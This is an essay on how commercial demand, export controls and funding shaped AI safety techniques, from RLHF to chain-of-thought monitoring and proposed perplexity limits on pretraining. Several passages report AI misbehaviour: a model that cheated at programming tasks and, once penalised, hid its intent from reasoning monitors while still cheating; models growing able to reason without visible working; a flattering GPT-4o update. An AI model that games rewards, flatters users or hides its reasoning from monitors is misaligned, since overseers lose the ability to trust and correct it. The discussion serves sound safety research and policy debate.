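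Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is another possible explanation for V3's low cost. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later wrote in *Nature* that it had not done this deliberately, but that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Distillation wouldn't explain the work on communication between chips, but it could have made V3 cheaper to train, so V3's low cost doesn't measure how much innovation the controls caused.

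The scarcity was also incomplete. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that major Chinese companies still obtained restricted chips, and uses traces in published code to work out which chips they trained on. It focuses on Tencent, a large video game company that had used Nvidia's restricted A100 in earlier research. It also finds that Chinese developers used better software to train leading models on weaker, unrestricted chips such as the H20. These findings make the controls look less effective. They also make the controls a weaker test of what a severe shortage would do, because companies could still get some of the best chips.

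Commentators disagree about how the export controls have affected Chinese progress overall. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings Institution article arguing that the controls may have sped it up by forcing engineers to use compute more efficiently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists faster algorithmic progress among the possible side effects that still need research. One could test whether the controls redirected research by sorting Chinese and American papers from before and after October 2022 by the resource they save. If the controls did, Chinese work on communication between chips should have grown faster than both American work on it and Chinese work on efficiency in general.

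DeepSeek's case gives some support to the prediction that limits on compute redirect research on algorithms, but little reason to hope that scarcity will produce safer ones. DeepSeek made the leading type of model cheaper but no easier to understand. It also published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could use them too.

### Why training from human feedback spread

Customers have had a clearer effect on which safety techniques companies use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began largely as safety research. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes a way to teach a system goals that are hard to write down as a formula. The researchers showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons,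 which took less than an hour of a person's time.

The technique became commercially important once OpenAI applied it to language models. In the InstructGPT experiments, people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Even for the largest version, RLHF used less than 2% as much compute as training GPT-3. OpenAI made these models the default for its business customers in January 2022 and used nearly the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released that November. Other developers adopted similar training.

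Companies adopted RLHF without needing government subsidies. Customers notice straight away when a model ignores their instructions or insults them, so Nielsen's "safety loop" worked well. Developers could also add RLHF to the models they already had. The basic method had existed for years before companies found a product that needed it, which suggests that they adopted it because it was useful.

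Demand also influenced what training rewarded. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Pressure from users corrected an obvious fault that pursuing their approval had helped create, but they may never complain about milder flattery because many of them like it.

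### Whether this research mainly sped up AI

If RLHF made AI products successful, it may also have brought more money into AI and hastened the dangers its inventors wanted to prevent. Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's lead author, answered this criticism in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

Christiano argued that researchers need to try basic solutions before they can make much progress on harder alignment problems, and that many of the more ambitious proposals use the same technical ingredients. He thought RLHF had mattered little to companies' revenue up to that point, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that developers would have found RLHF themselves once it became more valuable. He also warned that holding back such techniques would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, making progress more abrupt when they caught up. But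 he did not think all work on RLHF was good for safety, and he wanted researchers to aim at real alignment problems.

One critic, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the essay appeared, argued that RLHF had been important to ChatGPT's success and that this success had drawn a great deal of investment into AI. On this view, the harm from the extra compute and competition outweighs the benefit of whatever alignment researchers learned.

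The InstructGPT experiments provide some evidence for both sides. Models trained only to imitate people's written answers also beat plain GPT-3, which supports Christiano's view that a simpler substitute for RLHF existed. But RLHF did better still, and a modest difference in quality might decide whether a chatbot becomes a sensation. No one can observe what would have happened if safety researchers had not worked on RLHF.

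I find Christiano's claim that someone else would have developed RLHF more convincing than his claim that it mattered little commercially. The method needs only a language model, some paid raters and a standard learning algorithm, and companies had a strong incentive to make their models easier to use. If that is right, safety researchers probably developed RLHF only somewhat earlier than others would have. They would then deserve less blame for the investment boom and less credit for the safer behaviour, since both would have come anyway.

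### Reasoning that people can read

Developers adopted RLHF partly for safety reasons. They adopted readable reasoning almost entirely because it made models more capable, and then found that it helped with safety.

Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that even frontier models can't solve a complex problem in a single step of computation, so they write down an intermediate result and read it back, much as a person works through a sum on paper. Researchers call this written working a chain of thought. In 2022 Google researchers prompted a large model to work in steps, and the share of school mathematics problems it solved rose from 18% to 57%.

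OpenAI then trained models to produce this kind of reasoning for themselves. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that results in mid-2023 convinced the company it could scale up that training. Because the models had first learned from human writing, their reasoning was mostly in ordinary language.

A few developers accepted slightly worse performance to keep their models' reasoning readable. An early version of DeepSeek's R1 mixed languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language. This made the reasoning easier for people to follow but slightly lowered the model's performance. The loss was a small safety tax, although DeepSeek accepted it for the benefit of users rather than for safety.

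Readable reasoning lets a developer look for signs of bad intentions before a model acts. In 2025 OpenAI tested this on a model that sometimes cheated at programming tasks. An automated monitor that could read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called such monitoring promising but fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect it.

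For a while the evidence was reassuring. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that frontier models had little control over what their reasoning contained, which made it harder for them to mislead a monitor.

By December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, was much less reassuring. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

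One of AISI's measures is the hardest mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas no earlier model in the tests solved problems that would take longer than about six minutes. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is less useful if the model can do that much without writing anything down.

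OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied two abilities that could make a model's written reasoning less informative. They found that models became better at solving problems without written reasoning as pretraining improved and with some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. Neither ability directly measures how well a monitor would work, but Wang and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

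Another part of OpenAI's experiment on programming tasks shows how a training decision can do similar damage. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues report that when they penalised the model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it eventually stopped revealing the intention but still cheated often. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving much better than it was. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on what models write in their reasoning.

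These findings differ in how well they show cause. AISI compared successive models, which differ in size, data and training at once. Wang and colleagues examined individual stages of development, so their study is more useful for explaining the trend. OpenAI's experiment gives the clearest evidence of cause because it compared training with and without the penalty.

Competition may make the problem worse. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built Astra with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitoring, which asked developers to report this kind of change. If the report is right, a developer that understood the value of readable reasoning still chose a design that put it at risk.

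That would be unsurprising, because developers adopted readable reasoning mainly to solve hard problems, not for oversight. They will need it less as models learn to do more in a single step, and they may have to start making sacrifices to keep its benefit for oversight.

An extra stage of training may restore some of the lost monitorability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They tried it on three kinds of test model whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and monitoring improved in every case. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning was still intact. However, a frontier developer would need a reason to add this stage if customers didn't notice the difference.

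### Public and philanthropic money

Funders outside the companies can pay for safety work that customers won't, but their budgets are small by the industry's standards. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical work. AISI opened its Alignment Project the same year with £15 million, or about $20 million. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, an average of $125 billion a year. The two grant programmes together equal about 0.05% of that yearly average.

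The comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of a data centre's work isn't research and AI companies employ their own safety researchers. But it shows why grants are unlikely to pay for the largest training runs of a safer method. Outside funders can more easily afford small-scale experiments, independent testing and work on techniques that companies can add to models they have already trained.

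Public money has produced results of this kind. AISI researchers worked on *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering dangerous biology out of training data. The institute's tests of models before release have also given outsiders some of the best evidence that monitoring is becoming harder. These projects have added useful knowledge but haven't replaced the leading method.

It is hard to know how much of this work would have happened without the money. Funders choose the projects that look most promising, so a list of successful grants would be impressive even if the researchers could have found support elsewhere. The grant programmes could learn more by copying Howell's study of energy grants. If they scored applications and published what happened to the projects just above and just below the cut-off, others could estimate the grants' effect.

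### Speeding up helpful capabilities

Most safety funding goes to research on AI models themselves. The research organisation Forethought instead wants governments to limit the most dangerous capabilities of AI and speed up those that would help people manage the risks. It makes this proposal in *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note it describes as work in progress.

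Forethought considers AI research the most worrying capability, because an AI system that could fully automate it might improve AI extremely quickly. It therefore suggests giving an international project a monopoly on training runs that both exceed a compute threshold and aim to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce something as dangerous as an engineered pathogen. Companies could still train other large models, subject to capability audits or supervisors working inside the company.

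The capabilities to encourage, which Forethought calls "artificial wisdom", include forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, education and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could fund them with grants or prizes, build them directly, or promise in advance to buy access to a system that passes certain tests. A promise to buy would be closest to the guaranteed demand that Germany's feed-in tariff gave solar manufacturers, because the government would pay the developer only if the product worked.

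This approach would leave companies with more to sell than a ban on all frontier development would. It could also reduce the incentive for countries outside the project to race, since they would share many of the benefits. A country might even welcome a rival's use of some capabilities. For example, if two governments both had AI that could find treaties they would each prefer, neither would be worse off because the other had it.

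Forethought recognises that someone might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one by training it further. A reader commenting on the note raises a more basic problem, which is that AI capable of doing AI research is hard to define. I think this has become a serious weakness, because AI companies now use the same general models to write ordinary software and to help with their own research. A rule against the second use would be hard to enforce without restricting the first. Software is also a major source of their income, so they are less likely to accept the rule as a minor inconvenience.

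The positive half of the proposal doesn't depend on that definition, so governments could start buying better forecasting tools now. But the tools would probably run on general-purpose models, so some of the money would also improve those models, as with Drago's assistants.

### A shared limit on pretraining

In late 2026 the companies began to discuss limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text, with lower values meaning better prediction. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, the error that scaling laws usually describe. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.7 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

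*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal, under which developers would commit not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. This is very close to Bostrom's original strategy, since the companies would hold back one technology until another was ready.

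*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports a broader proposal that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made on 30 November. They want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to require evidence of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggest perplexity as a common measure, but don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They argue that companies need common rules so that careful ones don't fall behind, and say OpenAI's pause in September hurt its competitive position.

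How soon a developer reached a limit would depend heavily on when the limit was set. OpenAI published log-perplexities for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A developer would reach a limit set 0.02 below its current model's log-perplexity in 11 months at the earlier rate and in less than seven weeks at the later rate.

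Comparing companies would also require care. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. This lowers their perplexity per token, so they would look closer to the limit than they are in a simple comparison. An agreed set of texts and a measure that doesn't depend on tokenization could solve much of this problem.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

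Pretraining loss doesn't reflect progress from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网 (ifeng), 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, yet scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat with little sacrifice, by changing training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability,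 its ability to avoid monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

The third objection concerns directed technical change. Kaplan expects that limiting one kind of progress would make another, worse kind more attractive. There is good reason to think companies could switch. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes from the published figures that almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came after pretraining. But no limit on pretraining was in force during those years, so while the figures show what reinforcement learning can achieve, they don't show how strongly a limit would redirect research.

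In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov analysed 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. At a constant perplexity, the models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same ratio held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress (the 95% interval for the remaining speed is 35% to 75%). The real slowdown could be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining might put more effort into everything else.

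In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support such a limit because halving the speed of progress would still give safety researchers more time. Their support depends on a reasonable third party judging compliance, and they prefer other ways of slowing down. They think auditors would catch the most obvious cheating. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better pretraining algorithms during the limit and then use them all at once when it ended, so they would restrict research on those algorithms too. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes a similar concern to Anthropic.

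The findings of Wang and colleagues suggest that a limit on perplexity could both help and hurt efforts to preserve readable reasoning. Better pretraining makes models more able to solve problems without writing anything down, and a limit should slow this. But if companies responded with more reinforcement learning, their models could gain more control over what they write. Companies that adopted a limit could help show whether this happens by reporting how they divided their research compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning before and after it took effect.
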